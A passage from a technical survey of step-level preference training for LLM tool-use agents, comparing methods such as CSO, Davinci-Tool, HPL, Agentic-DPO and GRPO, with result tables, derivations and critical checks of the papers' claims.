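In IPR (iterative step-level process refinement), as Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, the model takes over from an expert at each step in turn, and repeated runs from that step are used to estimate the expected reward. Five runs for each of two actions at each of ten steps would mean 100 completions for one task, where ETO needs one new attempt. In their tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks, IPR averaged 63.8 and ETO 63.5, so the finer labels improved the average very little.

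### How Critical Step Optimization builds a pair

A cheaper approach is to replay only the steps that look important. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, do this with a method they call CSO. It uses an AI judge to decide where to look, then replay to decide whether to keep a pair. Their agent, CK-Pro-8B, is an 8-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to browse the web, handle files and call tools. The procedure has five stages:

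1. The agent attempts the training tasks, and the software keeps only the failed attempts.
2. At each step of a failed attempt, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions.
3. Claude also acts as the judge and scores the original action and each alternative from 0 to 1. The step becomes a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
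4. The software puts each alternative that scored above 0.65 in place of the original action, and the 8-billion-parameter agent continues from there to the end of the task.
5. If the new attempt succeeds, the alternative and the original become the chosen and rejected halves of a pair. If it fails, the software discards that alternative.

The fourth stage limits the training targets to steps the agent can follow through on. If Claude finished the task, the success might be due to its later decisions, and the pair could teach the smaller model to start something it cannot complete.

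The judge follows a scoring guide that gives 35% of the weight to correct code and 25% to relevance. The rest goes to building on earlier steps, using available information and reasoning clearly. The judge must also mark down actions that copy answers from GAIA datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Agents that search the live web can evidently find material from the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about GAIA scores in general.

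### Results and ablations

Li and colleagues compared CSO with several other ways of training the same agent. Among these, RFT continues SFT on the agent's own successful attempts, and Step-DPO builds pairs at every step from the judge's scores, without replay. GAIA-Text-103 consists of the 103 GAIA questions that need only text, and XBench-DeepSearch has 100 difficult search tasks. All scores are percentages.

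| Method | GAIA-Text-103 | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.9 | 23.0 |
| RFT | 34.9 | 20.0 |
| ETO | 38.9 | 22.0 |
| Step-DPO | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| IPR | 44.6 | 24.0 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29.0 |

Li and colleagues report relative gains over SFT of 37% and 26%. CSO also outscored GPT-4.1, now an old model, which scored 45.6 and 27.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which supplied both the alternatives and the judgements, still scored much higher, at 62.1 and 41.0.

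CSO's lead over IPR, the best competing method, is less secure. It is about five questions on GAIA and four on XBench, slightly less than the five points reported for both in the paper's text. A score near 50% on a test of 103 questions has a standard error of about five points, so this lead could be luck. CSO's gain of nearly fourteen points over SFT is much less likely to be luck.

Removing one part of the method at a time gives better evidence about the labels, because the model, the tasks and the loss stay the same:

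| How the pairs were selected | Pairs | GAIA-Text-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and replay | 671 | 49.5 |
| Replay only | 1,967 | 48.5 |
| Judge only | 4,126 | 43.6 |

Without replay, the agent trained on six times as many pairs but answered about six fewer questions correctly. Removing the judge reduced the number of correct answers by only one. Replay therefore seems to be what makes the labels useful, while the judge mainly reduces the number of replays.

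According to the paper, CSO needs supervision at only 16% of trajectory steps. That percentage matches 671 divided by 4,126, so it appears to be the share of the judge's pairs that passed the replay check, not the share of all steps the agent took.

The score also varied with the source of the two actions in each pair. It was 49.5% when an expert's successful action was paired with the agent's own failed one, 46.6% when both actions came from the expert, and 42.7% when both came from the agent.

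CSO's results also depend on how capable the expert and judge models are. On GAIA's easiest level, where SFT scored 46.2%, CSO scored 61.5% with Claude as both expert and judge. It scored 56.4% with Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model, as the expert, 53.8% with GPT-4.1 as the expert, and 53.3% with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

Other settings had smaller effects. With three alternatives per step instead of five, the scores fell to 46.6% on GAIA and 26% on XBench, while seven brought no improvement over five. Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.60 gave 48.5% on GAIA and 28% on XBench. The paper describes these thresholds as tighter and reports that they produced slightly fewer candidate steps. This is puzzling because any step that passes the original thresholds also passes these, so the number should have risen.

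Beyond the attempts that every method needs, CSO used about 168 million tokens per round. That is more than the 141 million for Step-DPO but fewer than the 212 million for ETO, which has to collect complete expert attempts.

Li and colleagues also repeated the whole process with fresh failures. On the easiest GAIA questions, CSO reached 61.5% in the second round and stayed there in the third, while ETO improved at first and then fell below SFT. Song and colleagues had already seen ETO decline after two or three rounds. The results fit both Song and colleagues' explanation, that ETO overfits to a fixed set of expert attempts, and Li and colleagues' explanation, that it penalises sound steps in failed attempts.

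### What a changed outcome proves

Li and colleagues describe their critical steps as ones where another action "demonstrably" turns failure into success, but one replay is weaker evidence than that. The method starts only from failed attempts, so the original action has already failed, and it then tries up to five alternatives once each.

Suppose the original action would succeed half the time and every alternative only 40% of the time. After the original has failed once, at least one of five alternatives succeeds with probability $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$. The resulting pair then favours the worse action, and replay can never produce a pair that favours the original. The search trees in ToolBench have a similar bias, since the chosen action is always the last one tried.

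CSO relies on the expert and the judge to guard against this. Claude is much stronger than the 8-billion-parameter agent, so its alternatives are likely to be better, and each must score at least 0.2 above the original. The labels therefore depend partly on trusting Claude, which may be one reason the results get worse with a weaker expert or judge. Rerunning the original action a few times from the same state would test the labels more directly.

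Of the judge-flagged steps that the researchers examined by hand, 26% involved a wrong tool or a badly worded query, 25% a reasoning error, and 13% a misunderstanding of the task. These look like real mistakes, but the researchers did not measure how often the original action would have succeeded on another try.

### Restorable environments in Davinci-Tool

CSO's agent searches the live web, where a page may change or fail to load between the original attempt and the replay. *Davinci-Tool* avoids this by building artificial environments that the software can restore exactly to an earlier state. Its 191 environments cover areas such as healthcare, shopping and banking. Each contains records, rules and working tools, and some tasks combine several environments. At the end of each task, a program runs that task's list of checks.

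Training begins with SFT. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a 30-billion-parameter model, learns from 30,395 successful demonstrations, some from these environments and some from software that other people wrote. The preference pairs then come from the trained model itself:

1. The model attempts a task, always choosing its most probable output. Before each decision, the software saves the conversation and the state of the environment.
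2. The software selects up to ten of these decision points. At each one it samples two other actions from the model.
3. For each alternative, the software restores the saved state and runs the action. The model then continues to the end, again choosing its most probable output every time.
4. If one action at a decision point led to a run that passed every check and another did not, the two actions form a pair. Each decision point contributes at most one pair.

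The original attempt already shows what happened after the original actions, so a task needs at most 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 complete runs. The process yielded 1,150 pairs. The actions average about 70 tokens, and the text before them averages about 3,340. DPO trains only on the two actions in each pair, and the continuations are used only to label them.

This design uses no expert or judge. It also removes CSO's one-sided selection, since the starting attempt may have succeeded or failed, so the original action can be either the chosen or the rejected one. But both actions come from the model being trained, and CSO had its weakest result with that combination.

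Because the continuation is fixed, a label also describes the result of an action under that one continuation, rather than the average over everything the model might do next. If the environment is deterministic, a second replay gives the same result as the first. But training may change the model's most probable continuation, so an action that led to success may no longer do so.

### Small gains on top of large ones

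*Davinci-Tool* reports results on τ²-Bench's retail and telecom tasks, the multi-turn part of BFCL, and MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use various real tool servers. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Original model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 52.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| BFCL multi-turn | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

SFT added between 30 and 36 points, and DPO added between 2 and 3.5. The comparison is a little unfair to DPO, which had far fewer examples and less room for improvement. Of the failures that remained after SFT, DPO removed about a fifth on τ²-Bench but only 6% or 7% on the other two benchmarks.

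The gains look fragile when counted in tasks. DPO solved seven more of the 114 retail tasks and no more of the telecom tasks, where SFT had already reached 96.5%. On MCP-Atlas, the improvement was three tasks out of 89, which could easily be due to chance.

The BFCL gain is 17 tasks out of 800, almost all from the category where the user leaves out a necessary detail. Accuracy there rose from 47% to 55%, or 16 tasks. It fell from 63% to 61.5% in the category where a necessary function is missing, and rose by one point in each of the other two. The pairs seem to have improved the model's response to incomplete requests without making it generally better at recognising what it cannot do.

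The source of the gain is uncertain because *Davinci-Tool* does not compare DPO with further SFT on the 1,150 chosen actions, or with DPO on pairs not checked by replay. Its results show that a model that was already well trained improved modestly after DPO on a small set of replayed pairs. CSO's comparison of judged and replayed pairs is better evidence that the replay itself matters.

Both methods also need a task with a known answer or a program that can check the result, and *Davinci-Tool* needs a way to undo everything the agent has done. A real shop cannot issue a refund, see how the conversation ends and then return to the moment before the refund. For such actions, replay is practical only in a simulation, and the labels are only as good as the simulation's rules and simulated customers.

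### Whether single steps are too short-sighted

Some researchers doubt that single actions are the right unit. Gao, Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent fetching an apple from a fridge. The agent has to walk to the fridge, open it and take the apple, and each action is worth little without the others. They also argue that single-step labels are noisy, because a limited budget allows only a few runs from each step.

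Replay partly answers this objection. The value $q(s,a)$ includes everything that happens afterwards, so opening the fridge gets credit for the apple if the agent then takes it. Replay works less well when the agent doesn't yet know how to continue. Suppose the right first step works only if the agent follows it with a second step that it takes 2% of the time. Then 98% of replays will mark the first step as a failure, and even five tries have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one success. CSO has this weakness because it makes the agent finish the task alone, which also keeps its pairs within the agent's reach.

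Gao, Sun and colleagues propose Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), which compares groups of consecutive actions. The method cuts an expert's attempt into groups and has the agent produce another group of the same length from the same starting point. It estimates each group's reward from five runs that start where the group ends. The DPO loss then treats each group as one long action. In the apple example, the sequence of walking, opening and taking would become the chosen half of a pair, so the agent could learn all three actions together.

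HPL also keeps the SFT loss, ETO's pairs of whole trajectories and IPR's step-level pairs. Training starts with short groups whose estimated rewards differ widely, then adds longer groups and closer comparisons in two further phases. On household tasks, online shopping and database queries, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged as follows:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 60.9 |
| ETO | 63.5 |
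| IPR | 63.8 |
| HPL, groups of three actions | 66.3 |
| HPL, groups chosen by GPT-4o | 67.3 |

Cutting the attempt after every third action worked almost as well as asking GPT-4o to find meaningful sub-tasks. When the researchers removed one loss at a time, removing the group loss reduced performance most. In a separate comparison, the score fell from 67.8 to 65.3 when the model was trained on all the groups from the start, so much of HPL's lead over IPR comes from the training schedule.

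Gao, Sun and colleagues also offer a theorem, which states that groups of a suitable length greatly reduce the noise in the loss while adding an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The required length is

$$k = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}{2\beta R_{\max}} \right\rceil$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, the proportion of a reward's value that remains for each step of delay. The benchmarks give a single reward at the end, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ close to 1, and there the formula asks for very long groups. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a maximum reward of 1, it requires 528 actions, far more than the groups of three that worked in practice. Rescaling the reward shortens this, but the case for groups still rests on the experiments more than on the theorem.

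Results from the simulated town provide some evidence that training on single steps need not make an agent short-sighted. Gao, Sheng and colleagues let their agents run for three simulated days. After SFT and DPO on single-step choices, characters controlled by a 14-billion-parameter model spent 36% of their time coordinating events, up from 8%, and 22% idle or off task, down from 31%. Their use of time also became much closer to that of human-controlled characters. Since SFT accounted for most of the improvement in the main scores, these results are better evidence for single-step supervision in general than for preference pairs.

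Repeating the process can also let single-step pairs teach changes that take more than one step. Once an agent has learned a better first step, its new failures start from states it rarely reached before, and the next round of replay can look for a better second step. This works only if the first round finds at least one success. A skill that needs several unfamiliar actions in a row may still require a demonstration, or a group of actions that the agent learns as a whole.

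## Agentic-DPO and the model's own mistakes as rejected actions

Once someone has collected expert trajectories, Agentic-DPO can build pairs without replay or a check on the final result. Chen and Yuille treat the expert's action in each state as the right one, then sample the current model to see what it would have done instead:

1. Train the model on the expert trajectories with SFT, and freeze a copy as the reference model.
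2. Take a batch of expert states. In each one, sample four actions from the current model without running them.
3. Discard any sample that the software cannot parse, and any that makes the expert's decision, meaning the same tool with the same arguments.
4. Of the remaining samples, reject the one to which the model gives the highest probability. The expert's action is the chosen one. If no samples remain, skip the state for this round.
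5. Train on these pairs with a DPO loss plus an SFT term.
6. Go back to step 2 with the updated model. The main experiments use five such rounds.

Sampling also filters the states. If the model takes the expert's action with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of four samples differs from the expert's action is $1 - p^4$, which is 94% at $p = 0.5$, 34% at 0.9 and 4% at 0.99. Most pairs therefore come from states where the model still departs from the expert, without anyone marking those states in advance.

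### Why a likely mistake teaches more

Chen and Yuille measure progress in a state by $-\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$, which is zero when the model always takes the expert action $a^*$. They show that the first small DPO step, in a model with independent logits, lowers this quantity at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big(1 - \pi(a^* \mid s) + \pi(a_l \mid s)\big)$$

In Mei Davis's opening state, the expert asks for a name and postcode. The bracket equals 1.35 if the rejected action is "search", which has probability 0.50, and 0.90 if it is "decline", which has probability 0.05. Rejecting the likelier mistake therefore makes the first step 1.5 times as effective. Choosing a likelier mistake can never more than double the effect, because $\pi(a_l \mid s)$ cannot exceed $1 - \pi(a^* \mid s)$.

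The difference matters more as training continues. This table shows the probabilities after raising the logit of "ask" by 2 and lowering that of the rejected action by 2:

| Rejected action | search | answer | ask | decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search | 0.044 | 0.197 | 0.726 | 0.033 |
| decline | 0.261 | 0.157 | 0.579 | 0.004 |

With "decline" rejected, the agent still searches with a made-up identifier about a quarter of the time.

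The first row also shows why Agentic-DPO resamples. "Answer" is now the most likely mistake, and a set of four new samples includes it 58% of the time. Rejecting it with a further move of 1 raises the probability of "ask" to 93%. A fixed dataset would have kept lowering the probability of "search", which the model had almost stopped choosing.

Pushing down a very unlikely action can make a mistake more likely if the model already favours that mistake. According to *SPS* (2026), when a few tokens dominate the model's distribution, pushing down a token of negligible probability barely affects that token and concentrates probability further on the dominant ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this effect to explain why DPO often works better with answers sampled from the current model, since the rejected answers then tend to be ones the model gives high probability. *Gradient-Gated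 DPO* (2026) offers another remedy, weakening the push on a rejected answer only once it has become very improbable.

Experiments disagree on whether both answers should come from the model being trained. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports that sampling from the current model generally helps. *3D-Properties* (2024) compared four ways to source the two answers and found that DPO worked best when both came from the model in training, whereas Agentic-DPO takes only the rejected answer from that model. In CSO's ablation on web agents, however, pairing an expert's success with the agent's own failure gave the best score. Perhaps the difference depends on whether the model can already produce a good action often enough. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, and that the rejected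 ones matter less once the contrast is large enough.

Chen and Yuille did not train a version with arbitrary wrong actions, so they have not tested their central idea directly. They found that increasing the number of samples per state from one to between two and four improved accuracy, but more samples added little. Even a single sample is the model's own action, so this experiment only compares likely mistakes with slightly likelier ones.

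The rule can also reject good actions, because nobody checks that the rejected action is worse. If the expert looks up Davis's pet bed first and the model would start with the office chair, Agentic-DPO rejects a good lookup. Choosing the most probable alternative may make this more common, since a well-trained model's most probable alternative is often sound. Messages to the customer raise the same problem if the software compares them as it compares arguments, because two wordings of one question then count as different decisions.

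*PivotRL* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, applies reinforcement learning at expert states and measures how much such strictness lowers performance. When only an exact copy of the expert's action earned a reward, the model scored 57.3% on τ²-Bench, below the 58.4% that SFT reached on the same data. Rewarding any action that a checker accepted raised the score to 59.7%.

### Separating the decision from the format

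Two tool calls can differ in what they do and in how they are written. DPO uses only the probabilities of the two strings, so its loss does not specify which difference the trainer wanted the model to learn.

The risk is greatest when the chosen and rejected texts always come from different models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied chatbot data in which one fixed model wrote every chosen answer and a smaller one wrote every rejected answer. Suppose a stylistic habit appears in a fraction $p_c$ of the chosen answers and $p_r$ of the rejected ones. A classifier that looks only at this habit then identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

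$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

With rates of 90% and 20%, that is 85%, regardless of the dataset's size. For a 1-billion-parameter model, DPO on answers from many models, ranked by a judge, raised the average score on four tests by 4.8 points. DPO on data from fixed pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested. Agentic-DPO has the same weakness by design, because every pair contains one action from an expert and one from the student.

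*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which DPO comes to rely on an irrelevant feature. Either the chosen answers have more of the feature on average, or the feature is correlated with real quality. According to *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a model learns such an average difference from the first gradient step.

For agents, the name of a tool can be such a feature. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that small misspellings in tool names cut Llama-3.1-8B's tool-selection accuracy from 58.1% to 37.1%, even though the tool descriptions did not change. A model that relies this heavily on names could easily learn from a preference pair that one name is better than another.

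Chen and Yuille describe the problem by splitting the log-probability of an action $u$, written in format $\phi$, into two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(u \text{ written as } \phi \mid s) \approx G_\theta(u \mid s) + H_\theta(\phi \mid s, u)$$

$G$ scores the decision and $H$ scores the way the string is written. The difference between the two actions in a pair then splits in the same way:

$$\Delta^\phi = \underbrace{G_\theta(a_w \mid s) - G_\theta(a_l \mid s)}_{\text{decision part}} + \underbrace{H_\theta(\phi \mid s, a_w) - H_\theta(\phi \mid s, a_l)}_{\text{format part}}$$

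Their remedy is to write the same pair in several formats. Suppose Davis has just given her name and postcode. The expert looks her up with them, while the model would call `find_user_id_by_email` with an invented address. Here is the expert's call under the original tool name and under a new one:

```
{"name": "find_user_id_by_name_zip",
 "arguments": {"first_name": "Mei", "last_name": "Davis", "zip": "80217"}}

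{"name": "lookup_customer_by_name_zip",
 "arguments": {"first_name": "Mei", "last_name": "Davis", "zip": "80217"}}
```

The software renames the tools in the instructions and in the rejected call too, so each pair stays in one format. Suppose the decision part is +1 in both versions, while the format part is +2 under the original names, which the model knows well, and −2 under the new ones. The two differences are then +3 and −1, which average to +1, the value of the decision part. Training only on the version with the original names would mostly reward the use of a familiar name.

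The average *gradient* of the format part has to cancel in training, and Chen and Yuille assume this without measuring it. They use four formats: the original, one that puts the call inside tags, one that renames the tools, and one that does both. Some features stay the same in all four. Both names above end in "by_name_zip", the arguments keep their names, and a message to the customer keeps the expert's or the student's wording.

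Moya and colleagues instead compare formats directly. They add "ties", pairs of answers with the same substance but different form, and label each answer as the winner half the time. The same call with and without tags would be one such pair. The loss on a tie is lowest when the preference gap is zero, so training reduces the model's preference for either form. A tie whose gap is already zero has no effect, so they select the ties with the largest gaps.

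### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

A tool call can fail because of how it is written. A missing brace can make it unreadable, and a year written as text can fail where the tool requires a number. *TTPA* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs for errors like these. While the model writes a call, the software finds tokens where several candidates have nearly the same probability and tries the alternatives. It then scores each finished call with a weighted checklist: valid format, right tool name, all required parameters, and correct parameter names, types and values. It pairs calls with different scores, treating the higher-scoring call as chosen and the other as rejected.

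These pairs also come from mistakes the model is close to making, but they target the details of a call more than the decision to make one. Changing an uncertain token can produce a different tool or date, but it will rarely turn a search into a question for Davis.

After training on 8,550 such pairs, Qwen2.5-7B's average pass rate rose from 46.3% to 86.0% on one set of ToolBench tasks and from 51.5% to 83.2% on another. On BFCL, accuracy rose by about three points when one tool was available and fell by one point when several were. Huang and colleagues compare the trained model with its untrained base and with other published models, but not with SFT on the correct calls, so it is unclear how much the rejected calls contributed. They also note that token-level sampling requires more computation.

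### Length scaling and the SFT term

A long message can affect training far more than a short call, because its log-probability sums over more tokens. To compensate, Chen and Yuille divide β by the square root of the number of tokens in the longer action. Without this scaling, a 100-token action would have roughly 6.25 times the effect of a 16-token one; with it, the ratio falls to roughly 2.5.

The full training loss is

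$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ and an unusually small β of 0.008. The SFT term, which the paper calls an anchor, keeps the expert's action from losing probability, as DPO alone allows. At the start of training the two terms pull in the same direction, since the average DPO step is then a scaled-down SFT step if the rejected actions are random draws. With the likeliest mistake as the rejected action, the two gradients no longer have exactly the same direction, but they still do not conflict. The proof covers only the first step.

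The SFT term is much larger than the preference term. In Davis's opening state, the SFT term pushes up the logit of "ask" by 0.425 units and the preference term by 0.004, before length scaling shrinks the second figure further. Chen and Yuille describe the preference gradient as an order of magnitude below the SFT anchor's, but in this example it is about a hundred times smaller. The SFT push fades as the expert's action becomes more likely, while the preference push stays near 0.004 because such a small β keeps the DPO weight close to one half. The two are roughly equal once the expert's action reaches 99% probability, when few states still produce a pair.

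The preference pairs therefore seem to act as a small correction during continued SFT, so it is important to know what the extra SFT would have achieved alone.

### Results and ablations

Chen and Yuille call the combination of rewritten formats and rewritten earlier steps policy-preserving augmentation (PPA). DFT is a variant of SFT that reweights the loss and uses no rejected actions. The success rates on the retail tasks of τ-bench were as follows.

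| Method | 2B model | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
| SFT with PPA | 22.1 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| DFT | 25.4 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| GRPO (online reinforcement learning) | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

At 9B, PPA adds only two points to SFT, and Agentic-DPO adds nearly eighteen more. Chen and Yuille attribute the larger gain to the contrast with the student's mistakes. But DFT achieves more than half of Agentic-DPO's improvement over plain SFT without rejected actions. Chen and Yuille do not state whether the model trained with SFT and PPA received as many updates as the Agentic-DPO model, and they report no ablation that uses the SFT term alone in the later rounds.

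Another reason for caution about the absolute scores is that the paper does not say whether the training and test tasks overlap. The training data are "released retail trajectories", and the test uses the originally released retail tasks. Any overlap would probably have raised the scores of all the trained models.

The ablations use StableToolBench. The second column of results averages nine kinds of change to the prompt or tool list, such as renamed tools, longer instructions and irrelevant extra tools. These are the scores for the 2B model:

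| Training | Standard prompts | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1 | 52.3 |
| SFT with PPA | 83.4 | 81.1 |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 85.5 |
| Agentic-DPO without PPA | 88.0 | 76.6 |
| Agentic-DPO without the SFT term | 72.5 | 68.2 |
| Agentic-DPO without the SFT warm-up | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Either PPA or preference pairs alone produce most of the gain on standard prompts. PPA matters more when the prompts change, because accuracy then drops by 11.4 points without it and 5.4 points with it. This is what one would expect if DPO without PPA learns partly from the format.

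Without the SFT term, the model scores eleven points below SFT with PPA, the method used in the warm-up. The preference loss alone therefore seems to have made a working agent worse. Without the warm-up, the model scores zero, which is harder to explain. Chen and Yuille say that its samples drifted from the required format, so the software could not read any of them. But the untrained 2B model scored 45.2%, and a state with no readable samples produces no preference pair, so something in the training must have destroyed an ability the model already had.

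The size of the advantage on changed prompts is also uncertain, because two of the paper's tables give different scores for SFT with PPA, 81.1% in the main results and about 61% in a breakdown by type of change. Agentic-DPO leads the first score by four points and the second by about 26.

Further rounds of sampling do not always help. The 2B model improved over several rounds and then began to overfit. The 4B model improved more slowly without a clear decline, and the 9B model reached its best score after one round. To test transfer, Chen and Yuille trained the 9B model on another dataset, ToolACE, and ran it on BFCL. On BFCL's Live portion, SFT lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 51.5%, and Agentic-DPO raised it to 57.2%.

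### Comparison with online reinforcement learning

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the current model attempt the same task several times. It scores the attempts and gives each one an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely if they come from other attempts. On τ-bench, the basic reward is a single pass or fail for the whole attempt, so every decision gets the same credit. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes MT-GRPO, which adds rewards for individual turns.

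If all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In *PivotRL*, this happened at 71% of randomly chosen turns. Agentic-DPO avoids this problem when all attempts fail, because the expert always supplies a good action. If the model gets a step right 5% of the time, for example, four samples contain both a success and a failure only 19% of the time, but they almost always contain a mistake to pair with the expert's action. Chen and Yuille attribute GRPO's weaker results on StableToolBench to groups with uniform outcomes. GRPO reached 88.6% there with the 9B model, and SFT with PPA reached 92.2%.

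On τ-bench at 9B, Agentic-DPO leads GRPO by 1.4 points, or fewer than two tasks out of 115, so the two are effectively level. But an Agentic-DPO step takes only 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a GRPO step takes 13.6 times as long because GRPO needs fresh conversations for every update. The reported explanation for the 1.6 figure covers only the scoring of two actions instead of one, so sampling new mistakes between rounds may add to it.

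*PivotRL* combines expert states with online sampling. Before training, it samples several actions at each expert state and keeps the states where results are mixed and the average result is low. This filter raised its τ²-Bench score from 59.7% to 63.8%. On software tasks, it matched full online reinforcement learning with about a quarter of the turns. However, SFT on the same data scored higher than both, with 37.4% against 32.7%.

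*PivotRL* also measured how much models forgot after training on agent tasks, using eight tests of unrelated skills such as mathematics and translation. SFT lowered scores by 9.8 points on average, while *PivotRL* left them almost unchanged. Agentic-DPO relies heavily on SFT, so it may also cause forgetting. Chen and Yuille's BFCL test is encouraging, but it covers only other tool-use tasks.

### States the expert never visited

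Agentic-DPO can form pairs only in states that appear in the expert trajectories, a limit that Chen and Yuille acknowledge. If an agent makes the wrong decision 5% of the time and never returns to the expert's path, it has left that path by the tenth decision in 37% of attempts. After leaving the path, it faces states for which it has no training pairs.

Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, argues that agents must recover from their own mistakes and that imitating expert trajectories is fundamentally limited. Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, likewise argue that the states a teacher labels matter as well as the quality of the labels. One remedy is to let the student act for a while and then ask the expert what to do next. Agentic-DPO could build pairs in the same way in the states the student reaches,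 but this would require running the environment and consulting the expert again.

PPA offers a substitute that needs fewer resources. It inserts a wrong call and an error message into the history just before an expert action, then adds a short thought about trying something else, leaving the expert's decision unchanged. Leaving out these histories roughly doubled the drop in accuracy on changed prompts, from 5.4 points to 10.7. But none of the nine prompt changes involves an earlier mistake, so the experiment does not show whether the agent became better at recovering from mistakes.

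The inserted mistakes are also harmless, because the call fails and the agent can carry on as planned. A premature exchange of Davis's pet bed and office chair, however, would succeed and change her order, so the expert's next step, offering her a return or an exchange, would be wrong.

GRPO trains on the states that its own mistakes lead to, yet it did no better than Agentic-DPO on τ-bench. Leaving those states out of training may matter less while an agent still fails at many of the steps the expert took. GRPO may also have learned little from its failures, since a final score of zero does not identify which step to change.

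## Losses that set the size of the preference gap

Each preference pair trains the model to take one action more often and another less often, and the loss determines how far the pair can move it. Plain DPO sets no limit, so researchers have proposed losses that aim for a gap of a particular size, including SLiC, IPO, Cal-DPO and RPO.

Much of this work describes its aim as "calibration", a word with several meanings. In *SLiC-HF* (SLiC stands for sequence likelihood calibration), Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) use it to mean training a model to give better outputs a higher probability than worse ones. In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) also want the implicit rewards to have the right size. If asking Mei Davis for her details is worth 0.4 more than searching with a guess, the implicit rewards of the two actions should also differ by 0.4.

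In research on agents, "calibrated" can also describe behaviour, meaning that an agent calls a tool about as often as the tool helps. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses the phrase "tool-use calibration" for DPO experiments whose aims include stopping a model from calling tools it does not have. (In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), calibration instead refers to whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.) A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, it may rank asking above searching in Davis's conversation and still call tools far too often overall.

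### Why plain DPO has no stopping point

Let $u_w$ be the change in the chosen action's log-probability from the reference model, and $u_l$ the change for the rejected action. With $h = u_w - u_l$, the preference gap is $m = \beta h$. Suppose many judges compare the same two actions in the same state, and a fraction $p$ of them prefer $a_w$. The average DPO loss and its slope are

$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad L'(m) = \sigma(m) - p$$

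The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 70% of the judges prefer asking, the best $m$ is 0.847 and the best $h$ is 0.847/β. At β = 0.1, this $h$ multiplies the odds of asking rather than searching by about 4,800, which is a large but finite change for a 70% preference.

If every judge prefers asking, the slope is $\sigma(m) - 1$, which is negative however large the gap becomes, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever β is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and point out that the KL penalty then has no influence on the optimal policy, which never takes the rejected action.

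A dataset with few labels per state can hide disagreement between judges. If 80% of judges would prefer asking, three labels will all favour it 51% of the time, and a single label can't show any disagreement. Most decision-level datasets, such as the one in *Davinci-Tool*, have one label per state. When a ToolBench search tree yields several pairs at one node, the same action is preferred in all of them, so they show no disagreement either.

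Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO with three actions, a, b and c, in a dataset where a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, once each. After 18,000 training steps, the policy chose action a every time at every β they tried. DPO also drives the probability of an action that never wins to zero. They expect this to be the more common problem in real data, because a large set of possible actions contains many that appear only once or twice. Rejected tool calls often appear this rarely and never win.

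The older two-stage method is less affected because its reward model never fits the labels perfectly. Fitting unanimous labels perfectly would require infinite rewards, but a reward model trained for a limited time gives finite ones, which the KL penalty can balance.

In practice, DPO's gap stays finite too, because training ends. Im and Li analyse a limited number of steps for this reason in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*. The gradient also shrinks as $m$ grows. With independent logits and plain gradient descent, each further unit of $m$ eventually takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. A network that sees opposite labels in two similar states may also treat them somewhat like conflicting labels for one state. So the size of the gap depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the rest of the data, none of which measures how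 much better the chosen action is.

The simplest fix is to assume that every label is correct with probability $c$. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this variant as cDPO. The loss is lowest when the gap for every pair is $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, so $c = 0.7$ gives the same 0.847 as before, but here the value of $c$ is assumed.

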